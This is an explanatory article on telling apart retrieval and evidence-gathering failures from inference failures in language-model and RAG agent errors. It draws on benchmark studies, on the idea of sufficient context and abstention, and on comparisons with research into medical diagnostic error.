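# Separating evidence-gathering failures from inference failures in language model errors

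## The steps from evidence to answer

A language model can answer a question wrongly because it lacked the evidence it needed or because it had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The right fix depends on which happened, since a better search engine won't help a model that misreads the search results, and better reasoning will do little if the model never received the relevant page. Telling the two apart is hard because the wrong answer usually looks the same either way.

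A model's *context* is the text it receives when it answers: the prompt, any documents, and the conversation so far. The model processes this text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In each layer of the model, *attention* gives every token position a set of weights over the positions before it, and the position takes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A model can also answer without a document, from what it can recall of its training. This is *stored knowledge*, which papers usually call parametric knowledge, after the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

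Stored knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so many systems add a search. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks documents that look relevant to the question, and the language model answers from them. According to *Retrieval from Within* (2026), this design is used because feeding a whole collection into one prompt takes too much computation, and because even models that accept very long prompts remain unreliable when the relevant evidence is sparse and scattered. In agentic RAG, the language model also runs the search. It writes a query, looks over the results, opens some, and then searches again or answers.

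### One wrong answer, six histories

In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed an agent of this sort through the question "Who married the publisher of abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" This is a *multi-hop question*, meaning that answering it requires linking facts from two or more passages. Here, Frederick Douglass published the paper, and Helen Pitts Douglass was his wife. The question comes from MuSiQue, a test set whose annotators marked the passages needed for each answer. These passages are the *gold evidence*, and the recorded answer, Helen Pitts Douglass, is the *gold answer*.

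The agent started with a keyword search for the newspaper, its publisher and a marriage. One of the top results mentioned William Cooper Nell, who, according to Wei and colleagues, wrote for The North Star but did not publish it. The agent opened a biography of Nell, searched for his wife, and read another passage about an irrelevant marriage. In its fifth round, it answered with Nell and Sarah Jane Emery. Douglass's biography was in the collection throughout. A second agent, which had the same search tools and a running list of unanswered sub-questions, found the biography.

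Suppose someone sees only the question and the answer "Sarah Jane Emery". At least six sequences of events could have produced that answer, but only the second happened.

1. The collection holds nothing on Douglass's marriage. No query can bring the passage back, and the agent settles for the nearest wedding it can find.
2. The collection holds the passage, but the agent never searches for it, because it is busy looking for Nell's wife.
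3. The search returns Douglass's biography, but the agent does not open it and answers from the short extracts on the results page.
4. The full passage is in the context, among many others, and the model misses it.
5. The model reads the passage, but its stored knowledge ties The North Star to Nell, and the stored association wins. Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict.
6. The model takes up all the evidence and puts it together wrongly. It treats writing for a newspaper as publishing it, and so picks out the wrong man's wife.

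Even the agent's search log would not separate step 1 from step 2, as Wei and colleagues point out, since in both cases the passage simply never turns up. They call a passage *unreachable* if no query would have made the retriever return it, and *unasked* if some query would have done so but the agent never issued it. (An unreachable passage may even be in the collection, if the retriever is poor enough.)

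Step 3 happens in deployed products. On 8 August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with live web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

An *evidence-gathering failure* is an error that occurs because the model, or the search system around it, did not search for needed evidence, did not find it, did not open it, or missed or ignored it once it was in the context (steps 1 to 4). An *inference failure* is an error that occurs when the model took up the needed evidence but combined, interpreted or reported it wrongly, as in step 6. Step 5 could belong to either category. Under these definitions, evidence-gathering continues after the search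 ends, until the model has taken up the evidence, but not every study divides the errors this way. Wei and colleagues, for instance, count almost any wrong answer as a reasoning error if the search had returned all the gold passages, which would include cases where the model overlooked a passage in its own prompt (step 4).

The distinction is older than language models. In *Thinking and Deciding*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes all thinking as search and inference. People search for possible answers, goals and evidence, then strengthen or weaken each possibility based on what they find. In his 1996 essay *Actively Open-minded Thinking*, Baron adds that logic covers only inference, so someone can reason without error and still go wrong by searching too little. Medical researchers have applied a similar split to real mistakes. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin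 and Gordon (2005) studied 100 diagnostic errors by internists and sorted the cognitive causes into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Faulty synthesis was the most common cognitive problem, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Few cases had only one cause. Seven errors were nobody's fault, and the other 93 had an average of 5.9 contributing factors each.

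### Borderline steps

Baron also notes that search and inference alternate in no fixed order, which makes several of the six steps hard to classify. In the North Star case, the agent first made a faulty inference, mistaking a contributor for the publisher, and so looked up the wrong man instead of Douglass. This misreading caused the final error, but the error still counts as an evidence-gathering failure because the model did not have Douglass's biography when it answered.

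Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, observed the same thing in people. Their 88 students worked through eight simulated cases on software that logged every screen they opened, then explained each diagnosis in writing. In the myocarditis case, 19 of the 28 students who got it wrong had missed an important piece of information. In the pneumothorax case, only 6 of 45 had, so most of those students had opened what they needed and still made the wrong diagnosis. When students skipped a test, it was often because they did not know which test the case called for, did not see that it mattered in that case, or had never considered the disease it would have revealed.

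Researchers can classify a failure to collect evidence as either a gathering error or an inference error. *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, a study of providers in the Philippines, classifies failing to ask about earlier pregnancies as an "exploratory" error, meaning a failure to gather information. But it classifies failing to order a blood test for a pale patient as a "synthesis" error, because the provider could already see the pallor and drew no conclusion from it.

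Errors at step 1 are also hard to classify because they can involve a failure of inference. If the collection holds nothing on Douglass's marriage, the model should say so, and a model that names a bride anyway has misjudged how much its evidence supports.

It can also be hard to tell from a model's final answer whether it missed a passage (step 4) or misused it (step 6). Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave a model the statements x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46 and asked for x3. The model answered 146. When 25,000 blank spaces separated the statements from the question, it copied the statements correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later concluded that it did not have the value of x2. This is an inference failure, because the model had already written the value down. If it had given only its final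 answer, a reader might well have assumed that it had missed the statements.

For step 5, the label depends on how the passage affected the model. If the passage had no effect, the model ignored it, and the failure is one of gathering. If the passage moved the model towards the right answer but not enough to change its output, the model weighed its evidence badly, which is closer to an inference failure. Walters and colleagues studied this in three open-weight models, using questions about footballers who had changed clubs. They estimated, layer by layer, which answer each model's internal state favoured. In failed cases, two of the models ranked the new club above the old one for part of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. In the third, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. Averaged over the upper layers, the page about the player still raised the new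 club's score in the failures, but it lowered the old club's score far less than in the successes.

The model seems to have taken in the evidence, which was then outweighed. But the prompts also stated the old club, so the experiment can't show whether the evidence was outweighed by stored knowledge or by the contradictory statement in the prompt. The researchers also didn't alter the model's internal states to test what caused the crossover.

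### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Some of the confusion about causes comes from the word *retrieval*, which means fetching documents from outside the prompt in work on RAG, typically with a search engine, but finding a passage already in the prompt in work on long prompts. Du and colleagues use the second meaning, which they define in a footnote as a model's ability to attend to and recite specific text from its context. So "perfect retrieval" may mean that the search engine returned every needed document, or that the model can quote the needed sentence from a long prompt.

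The overlap has some justification. *Retrieval from Within* points out that attention already selects and weights information in response to a query, and asks how much of the retriever's job a single model could do internally. But the two operations need separate names when sorting errors, because an engineer would fix their failures in different places. From here on, *retrieval* means fetching documents from outside the prompt, and *locating* means finding a passage inside it. Failures at steps 1 and 2 are retrieval failures, and failures at step 4 are locating failures.

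### Why accuracy and attention do not settle the cause

Accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly, gives all six histories the same score of zero. It can also stay nearly the same while the causes of errors change. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the second agent cut the number of wrong answers that lacked a gold passage from 382 to 234, but cut the total number of wrong answers only from 551 to 533.

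Right answers are no easier to interpret. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a retrieved document overlaps with a model's training data, the model can write text that matches the document from stored knowledge alone, and the output looks the same as if it had used the document. Asking about recent events reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Walters and colleagues built their questions from facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, and GPT-5.6 Luna still got 24 of 103 open questions right without search.

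Accuracy also depends on how annotators read the evidence, and their reading can be unreliable, as the North Star question shows. The introduction to the Library of Congress' online collection *Frederick Douglass Newspapers, 1847 to 1874* names Nell as the paper's first publisher. This makes the agent's turn towards Nell more understandable, though it doesn't make Sarah Jane Emery the right answer. The passage that the second agent found describes Helen Pitts Douglass as Douglass's second wife. A model that named his first wife would have scored zero for a true statement.

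Attention is how tokens draw on each other, but attention weights are weak evidence of whether the model used a passage to reach its answer. A large weight shows only that some position in some layer took in information from the passage. That information may have had nothing to do with the answer, and later layers may have overwritten it. A small weight also proves little, because the model can pick up a passage indirectly, through later tokens that have already absorbed its content. *ReFilter* (2026) gives a small example while promoting a rival design. In a RAG model called SRAG, a few tokens drew extreme attention, often tokens that did not line up with the answer, while most of the others drew almost none.

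Researchers who study radiologists faced much the same problem with gaze. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues tracked clinicians' eyes as they looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In the rest, the clinician had looked straight at it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains that the researchers divided these misses by viewing time. They counted less than 600 milliseconds on the nodule as a failure to recognise it (about 25% of errors) and anything longer as a wrong decision about it (about 45%). *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns that a single cut-off may misclassify errors, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports that 20 of 24 radiologists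 failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Attention weights are not eye movements, but they have the same limitation as evidence, because they record access to information without showing whether or how it was used.

An observer can learn more from blocking attention than from measuring it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested nine models on reasoning problems, withdrawing some of the support for an answer and checking whether each model kept or changed that answer as it should. It then blocked attention from the last input position to the evidence and the model's earlier answer. On bAbI, a set of simple synthetic puzzles, mean accuracy fell by 39.3 percentage points where the answer should have stayed the same and by 37.4 where it should have changed. On FOLIO, a set of logic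 problems, mean accuracy hardly changed, although it rose for some models and fell for others. The drop on bAbI suggests that the models had been using the evidence, their earlier answer, or both. But the unblocked runs used a different software backend and separately generated conversation histories, so the paper treats the comparison as descriptive, not causal.

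## Changing the evidence to find the fault

Blocking attention requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the most widely used models do not provide, but researchers can change the prompt without that access. If a model answers wrongly from twenty passages but correctly from the two that matter, it can evidently draw the conclusion, and something about the other eighteen interfered. Researchers make this comparison with *matched evidence conditions*, asking one model the same questions several times and changing only the evidence it receives.

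### Four versions of one question

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses four conditions. For the question about the publisher of The North Star, they would look like this:

- With no evidence, the model receives only the question. Any correct answer comes from stored knowledge or a lucky guess.
- With full context, it receives every passage that the dataset supplies for the question, so Douglass's biography sits among many irrelevant texts.
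- With retrieved evidence, a search component picks a few chunks from those same passages, and the model sees nothing else.
- With gold evidence, which Xia calls the oracle condition, it receives only the gold passages.

The instructions, the model's settings and the scoring stay the same throughout.

The gap between the gold-evidence score and the no-evidence score measures how much the evidence helps the model. If it is close to zero, the questions cannot separate the two kinds of failure, because the model either could answer them without the passages or could not use the passages even in isolation. The gap between gold evidence and full context measures how much the surrounding text lowers the score. The gap between gold evidence and retrieved evidence comes mostly from evidence the retriever missed and partly from irrelevant chunks it returned. The gap between the gold-evidence score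 and a perfect score remains even when the model has nothing to search for and little to sift. Most of this gap should be inference failure, but some of it comes from incomplete annotation and from correct answers in a form that the scorer rejects.

Xia tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the recorded answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.241 with no evidence, 0.590 with retrieved evidence, 0.733 with full context and 0.767 with gold evidence. Compared with gold evidence, its score was only 0.034 lower with full context, which includes all the irrelevant passages, but 0.177 lower with retrieved evidence. An engineer with these results would work on the retriever first. Even a retriever that returned exactly the gold evidence would leave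 the score 0.233 short of 1.

### The share of the evidence's value that survives

Scores from a single condition are hard to compare across models, because some models know more of the answers to begin with. Xia therefore calculates a ratio:

(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_c is the score in the condition of interest, such as full context. S_no is the score with no evidence, and S_oracle is the score with gold evidence. The denominator is how much the evidence raised the score when the model received it in isolation, and the numerator is how much it raised the score under more realistic conditions.

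Suppose that models A and B both score 0.60 with full context and 0.90 with gold evidence. Model A scores 0.10 with no evidence, so full context adds 0.50 and gold evidence adds 0.80, a ratio of 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Model B scores 0.50 with no evidence, so full context adds only 0.10 and gold evidence adds 0.40, a ratio of 0.25. The two models would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, even though A achieves well over half of its possible gain from the evidence and B achieves only a quarter.

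Subtracting the no-evidence score alone would not be enough. If two models each gain 0.30 from the full context, but one would have gained 0.40 from gold evidence and the other 0.80, the ratios of full-context gain to gold-evidence gain are 0.75 and 0.375.

The ratio is undefined when gold evidence adds nothing, because the denominator is zero. When gold evidence lowers the score, the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless, so Xia discards those cases too. Xia sorted the 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups by type and discarded nine or ten groups for each of the three main models. All of the discarded groups consisted of comparison questions. Gemma3-12B scored 0.775 on its discarded groups both with gold evidence and with no evidence. The HotpotQA ratios therefore describe only the question types where gold evidence helped, and Xia also reports the plain scores for all 200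 questions.

A ratio can also exceed 1, because a model can score higher with retrieved text than with gold evidence. On Xia's synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.981 with retrieved chunks, 0.909 with gold passages and zero with no evidence, which gives a ratio of 1.079. The retrieved chunks could contain helpful neighbouring text that the annotators had not marked. Systems that retrieve step by step can also score above the gold-evidence result. A ratio below 0 means that the model did worse with the context than without it. Xia cuts every value off at 0 and 1 in the published averages, which makes them easier to read as percentages but hides both effects.

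### Xia's results

Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B. The models produced 18,000 answers across three datasets. One was synthetic, with evidence planted in contexts of up to 16,000 tokens. The other two, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. The retriever selected three chunks by matching keywords. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the five models.

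| Dataset | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Full context | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (200 questions) | 0.000–0.022 | 0.845–0.995 | 0.514–0.729 | 0.903–1.000 |
| HotpotQA (200 questions) | 0.241–0.352 | 0.552–0.592 | 0.649–0.744 | 0.761–0.830 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (500 questions) | 0.186–0.314 | 0.361–0.409 | 0.472–0.625 | 0.725–0.799 |

On the synthetic questions, every model did far better with a few retrieved chunks than with the full context. The models could use the evidence, but they used it much less effectively when it was inside a long text, and the loss grew with length. In a larger synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B's ratio for full context fell from 0.999 at 4,000 tokens to 0.163 at 32,000, while its ratio for retrieved evidence stayed at 1.000.

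The order reversed on the two Wikipedia datasets, where every model did better with the full context. A multi-hop question often does not name the subject of the second passage it depends on, so a keyword search can easily miss that passage. Xia reran the three main models with stronger retrievers that returned 16 chunks. Qwen2.5-14B's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.590 to as much as 0.663, still short of the 0.733 it reached with the full context. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the stronger retrievers brought Gemma3-12B's ratio to 0.362, close to the 0.369 it reached with the full context.

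So the same models failed mainly at different stages on different data. This study does not establish whether long contexts or retrieval is better, particularly as it covers no large commercial models and no retriever trained for multi-hop search.

### Why a gap between scores does not explain one error

The ratio describes a set of questions. For a single question, scores are often just 0 or 1, so the ratio is 0, 1 or undefined, and a lucky guess can flip it. Even identical requests can produce different answers. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, sometimes got a different verdict when they sent a model the same claim and evidence again.

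A deeper problem, which repeated runs would not solve, is that changing the evidence can show that the surrounding text made the difference without showing how. Suppose a model reliably answers a question from the gold passage and reliably fails with the full context. The full context is longer, contains rival names and dates, and may place the evidence where the model has trouble using it. The model may have missed the passage, or it may have found it and reasoned worse because of the length, as happened when Du and colleagues inserted blank spaces.

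Xia also tried to label individual errors automatically, using the passages that each model cited. The rule labelled a wrong answer as a failure to locate evidence if the model cited none of the gold passages, and as a failure to integrate evidence if it cited most of them. Xia and a second person then labelled 300 failures without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 213, and after they settled their differences, the automatic labels matched theirs on only 154. The rule found 74 integration failures, while the two people found 16. They more often judged that the cited evidence supported the correct answer but the model had written down the wrong value, name or format. That is still an inference failure under the definitions used here, but it needs a different fix. Xia therefore uses the automatic labels only to describe broad patterns.

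Pavlíček and colleagues came closer to identifying the causes of individual errors by comparing matched conditions and recording every intermediate step. They had a fact-checking system verify 293 claims, first against small collections containing only passages chosen from the annotators' evidence, then against full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. The same language model judged the claims each time. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

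The small stores revealed more about inference because almost any search of them succeeds. For 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, a single search returned a complete set of it. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as clearly supported or refuted, and the judging model had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself did not reach a decision. In the other 18, it did, but the system's validation rules overturned the decision.

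One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. The model's written reasoning concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no passage supporting this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which looks like the result of a failed search. Only the saved passages and the written reasoning show that the search had worked and that the model had reached the right conclusion before entering the wrong verdict.

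### Separating knowledge, documents and noise

A model given gold evidence must still extract the relevant ideas from it and then reason with them. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that removes the first step. Its benchmark uses research questions drawn from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students wrote each question, its answer, and a list of the concepts, theorems or formulas needed to derive the answer. They also collected documents that explain those concepts without giving the answer, and "noise" documents on the same topic that contribute nothing to the solution.

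A model attempts each question in four settings. It receives the question alone, with the list of concepts, with the relevant documents, or with both the relevant and noise documents. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across 14 models and the individual percentages for three of them.

| What the model receives | Average | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
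| Question only | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Question and concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Question, relevant and noise documents | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Comparing average scores across conditions separates three losses. Models score 19.5 points higher when they are given the concepts, a difference Ying and colleagues call knowledge loss. Scores drop by 12.5 points when models have to extract the concepts from documents, which the paper calls retrieval loss, and by another 11.7 when noise documents are added to the relevant ones. Even with every concept supplied, models fail about a quarter of the questions, and this is the benchmark's most direct measure of inference failure.

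Because the documents are already in the prompt, this "retrieval loss" covers both failures to find the relevant passage and failures to interpret it. A model may find the paragraph that states a theorem and still fail to turn it into a usable step.

Noise hurt some models much more than others, lowering Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by only 0.3. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with all the documents than with none. Ying and colleagues suggest that documents lead a model to abandon a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge without replacing it with one based on the evidence. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the noise documents had simply misled the models.

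The way the benchmark's questions were chosen makes the exact sizes of the losses uncertain. To exclude questions answerable from stored knowledge, the annotators kept only those that a test model failed in all three attempts without the concepts. Yet the 14 models later answered more than half of the questions with no documents, so the test model's failures evidently did not carry over to other models. The annotators also generally required the test model to fail at least once in three attempts *with* the concepts, which partly explains the remaining quarter of failures.

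Another concern is that the researchers shortened documents to fit the models' contexts, keeping only the first and last 15,000 characters of any text longer than 30,000. If this removed a theorem the model needed, the resulting error would still count as a failure to use the document, even though the model never received the relevant part.

Missing concepts and bad reasoning also often occur together. For five of the models, an AI judge examined 50 wrong answers each from the setting with all the documents. On average, it found a missing core concept in 40.2 of the 50 and a flaw in the reasoning process in 40.2, so at least 30 answers must have had both. Subtracting average scores produces separate losses even when individual errors have several causes.

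### Judging a context without an answer key

All these tests depend on people having marked the evidence in advance. A company that runs a RAG system on its own files has questions and search results, but usually no marked passages and often no recorded answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs neither. It defines a context as *sufficient* for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that it could be an answer to that question, so if the question asks for someone's birthplace, the context has to yield a place.

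Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. If one passage said that William Cooper Nell published The North Star, another said that he married Sarah Jane Emery, and nothing contradicted them, the context would be sufficient for the question about the publisher's wife. A model that answered "Sarah Jane Emery" would have used its evidence properly but still be wrong according to the answer key. Joren and colleagues accept this because they want a test that works on live questions, whose right answers nobody yet knows, and that isn't affected by mistakes in a dataset's recorded answers.

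The definition of sufficient context needs extra rules for difficult cases. For multi-hop questions, the model is allowed to combine facts from the context but not to supply a missing fact. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

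When a question is ambiguous, the context is sufficient only if it distinguishes the possible meanings and contains an answer for each. "What sport does Mia play?" could refer to several people, but a context is sufficient if it states that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. When the context itself is ambiguous, it must also contain information that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the context also mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient.

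Judging this by hand would be slow, so Joren and colleagues had a language model do it. People first labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and contexts. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the definition, one worked example, and instructions to break each question into smaller ones and answer those before giving a verdict. It agreed with the human labels on 107 of the 115 pairs (93%). Because the sample is small, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%. A cruder method, checking whether the recorded answer appears in the context, reached 81%, but it only works when there is a recorded answer.

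### Errors with and without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues used the rater to divide benchmark questions into those with sufficient and those with insufficient context, and compared the models' errors in each group. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies the passages. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024, so the figures are best read as historical.

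| Model | Correct with sufficient context (MuSiQue) | Correct with insufficient context (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% |

The errors in the sufficient group show that a better search would not have fixed everything. But they are not all inference failures, since the model may have overlooked the crucial passage. Joren and colleagues examined individual errors in this group. In some, the model had failed to combine the facts, and in others the recorded answer disagreed with the source. They could not determine the cause of a substantial number of the errors.

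Even when the context was insufficient, the stronger models answered 35–62% of the questions correctly across the datasets. Joren and colleagues think that stored knowledge explains most of this, since the models could also answer many of the questions with no context. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, as with yes-or-no questions or a question about which of two bands has more members, and occasionally the rater was wrong. Sometimes the model had to combine the context with stored knowledge. One question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context named the film's actresses, and the model had to remember the role.

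These correct answers make it harder to assign blame based on whether the evidence was sufficient. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI systems, divides 437 cases in a similar way. It attributes 95 wrong answers to insufficient retrieval and 15 to reasoning over sufficient evidence, with nine further cases lost to technical faults. But the models also gave 254 correct answers when retrieval was incomplete. They were right in 73% of such cases, compared with 81% (64 of 79) when retrieval was sufficient. Since the models usually answered correctly despite incomplete evidence, it may not have caused all 95 errors.

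Supplying the missing evidence and asking again can show whether its absence caused the error. *MemTrace* (2026) reports such a test on systems that store information from earlier conversations and look it up later. With the gold memories (those containing the needed evidence) in its prompt, a model could answer 80–85% of the questions, while the production memory systems answered between 0% and 33.8%. *MemTrace* also tested whether a simple retriever could find the gold memories. It usually could, and the most common failure was a wrong answer to a question whose evidence was retrievable.

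A yes-or-no label for sufficiency is also too coarse for many real questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the available material only partly covers, so a model should answer some parts and decline others. It describes a benchmark that grades evidence on five levels, including one for evidence that gives only partial support but still allows the answer to be inferred.

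### Deciding when not to answer

Because the rater needs only a question and a context, a system can run it before answering and decline when the evidence is insufficient. Models were poor at declining on their own. In one comparison by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved documents but only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them. The documents often did not contain the answer, but having them apparently made the models more likely to give one.

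Declining every question with insufficient context would lose the correct answers that models give to some of those questions. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They made this prediction with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and withheld answers whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Whoever runs the system can set the threshold. A strict one gives fewer but more reliable answers, which might suit a medical service.

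Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gains, over 10%, came from Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was surest about. On MuSiQue, where the same model got few questions right, the label added nothing. The gain therefore depends on the model having some ability to answer the questions, and on its confidence not already containing the same information.

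Evidence can be sufficient and still be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models under four matched conditions, each with five passages. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. They treated declining as the only correct response, but prompting the models to decline failed. Such a context can still be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that repeats the false answer has drawn the right conclusion from bad evidence, and it could have detected the error only by using its stored knowledge or noticing something odd in the text. Whether its answer counts as a failure depends on whether its task was to report the documents' contents or to give the true answer.

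### The same question with and without its evidence

Joren and colleagues compared questions that happened to have sufficient context with different questions that didn't. If the questions without it were also harder, or about more obscure subjects, some of the difference in accuracy was not caused by the evidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by giving every question two contexts, one sufficient and the other nearly the same text with the key information removed, blurred or replaced. For multi-hop questions, they swapped one supporting passage for an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the text and two postgraduate students checked that the answer was gone, discarding more than a fifth of the rewrites. The resulting benchmark has 3,344 examples.

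The researchers told 39 open-weight models from seven families to answer only from the context and to say "I don't know" if it was insufficient. A model could fail by answering from the insufficient context (*over-answering*) or by declining to answer from the sufficient one (*over-abstention*). By their count, 35 of the 39 leaned towards over-answering.

Scoring each question's two contexts as a pair reveals a weakness that separate averages hide. Qwen3.6-27B, in the mode where it reasons at length before answering, gave the correct answer for 81.4% of the sufficient contexts but declined to answer for only 43.4% of the insufficient ones. Its paired score, the share of pairs in which it responded correctly both with and without the key fact, was only 33.8%. With the long reasoning switched off, that score was 55.2%. But long reasoning raised the paired score of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from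 52.5% to 64.4%, the best result in the study.

Some over-answering produced the correct answer even though the evidence for it was gone. Zhang and colleagues call this *internal knowledge leakage*, and it rose with model size in most families. They count these responses as errors because the instructions ruled out stored knowledge, whereas Joren and colleagues would have counted them as correct. The source of an answer may not matter to someone who wants to know the capital of a country, but it would matter a great deal to someone checking what a contract says, because a model that fills gaps from memory is just as fluent when its memory is wrong.

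Over-abstention is harder to interpret because the paired contexts cannot show whether the model missed the key sentence or read it and judged it inadequate.

Zhang and colleagues also used such pairs to train models, rewarding correct answers when the context was sufficient and "I don't know" when it was not. On multi-hop questions, this raised the paired score of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.0% to 61.0%. They then trained the same model on unmatched data, in which multi-hop questions always had sufficient context and single-hop questions never did. This model declined 61.7% of single-hop questions with sufficient context and answered 63.4% of multi-hop questions with insufficient context. When they reversed the two sources, it declined 95.6% of multi-hop questions with sufficient context. The model had apparently learned to decide whether to answer based mostly on the type of question rather than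 the evidence. It would have scored very well on a test set with the same mismatch as its training data.

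## Evidence the search never delivered

When researchers give a model its evidence, they know what it had to work with. An agent that runs its own searches can fail to retrieve a passage that is in the collection, even when one more query would have found it.

### How a search loses a passage

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model a search agent as having three actions: searching, fetching a page, and stopping to answer. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a *snippet*. The agent's earlier queries and their results stay in its context and influence its next action.

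The agent can lose a needed passage at several points. It may search for the wrong thing, or use words that the passage does not contain. The search engine may rank the passage sixth when the agent sees only five results. The agent may see the right result but open a different one. Because it bases each new query on the previous results, one miss makes the next more likely. It may also stop searching before it finds the passage.

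*OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that generates long search runs for training agents, includes a run that failed because the agent never opened a page. The task was to identify a musician from clues that included an album title, a number of record labels and an interview. The agent broke the question down correctly and ran 64 searches, but no snippet contained the discography it needed. It considered J. Cole, Paul Simon and Jimmy Eat World, among others, before settling on Tyler, The Creator, with a stated confidence of 55%. It credited him with a 35th album that does not exist. The right answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife artist.

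An agent can also find evidence and then discard it. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents look for the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. For one question, the retriever ranked two of the gold papers first and fifth, and a tool-calling agent and a deep research agent both retrieved them in their first search. The tool-calling agent kept only one of them in its final ranking, and the deep research agent kept neither. In another search, three of the four gold papers were among the retriever's top 30 results, but the agents' follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed them.

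### Unreachable and unasked passages

Wei and colleagues distinguish unreachable passages, which no query would retrieve, from unasked ones, which the agent never searched for. The distinction matters for repairs because a better retriever or a larger collection can deliver an unreachable passage, but neither will help much if the agent searches for the wrong thing, such as the wrong man's wife.

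Rerunning a question can show that a passage was reachable if only the agent's method of choosing queries changes and the collection and retriever stay the same. If the passage turns up, some query returns it, and the first agent never issued such a query. The retriever has to stay fixed because a better one might return the passage for the same queries that failed before. If the passage doesn't turn up, it may still be reachable, because the second agent may also have missed the right query. Nobody can prove directly that a passage was unreachable, because that would mean trying every possible query.

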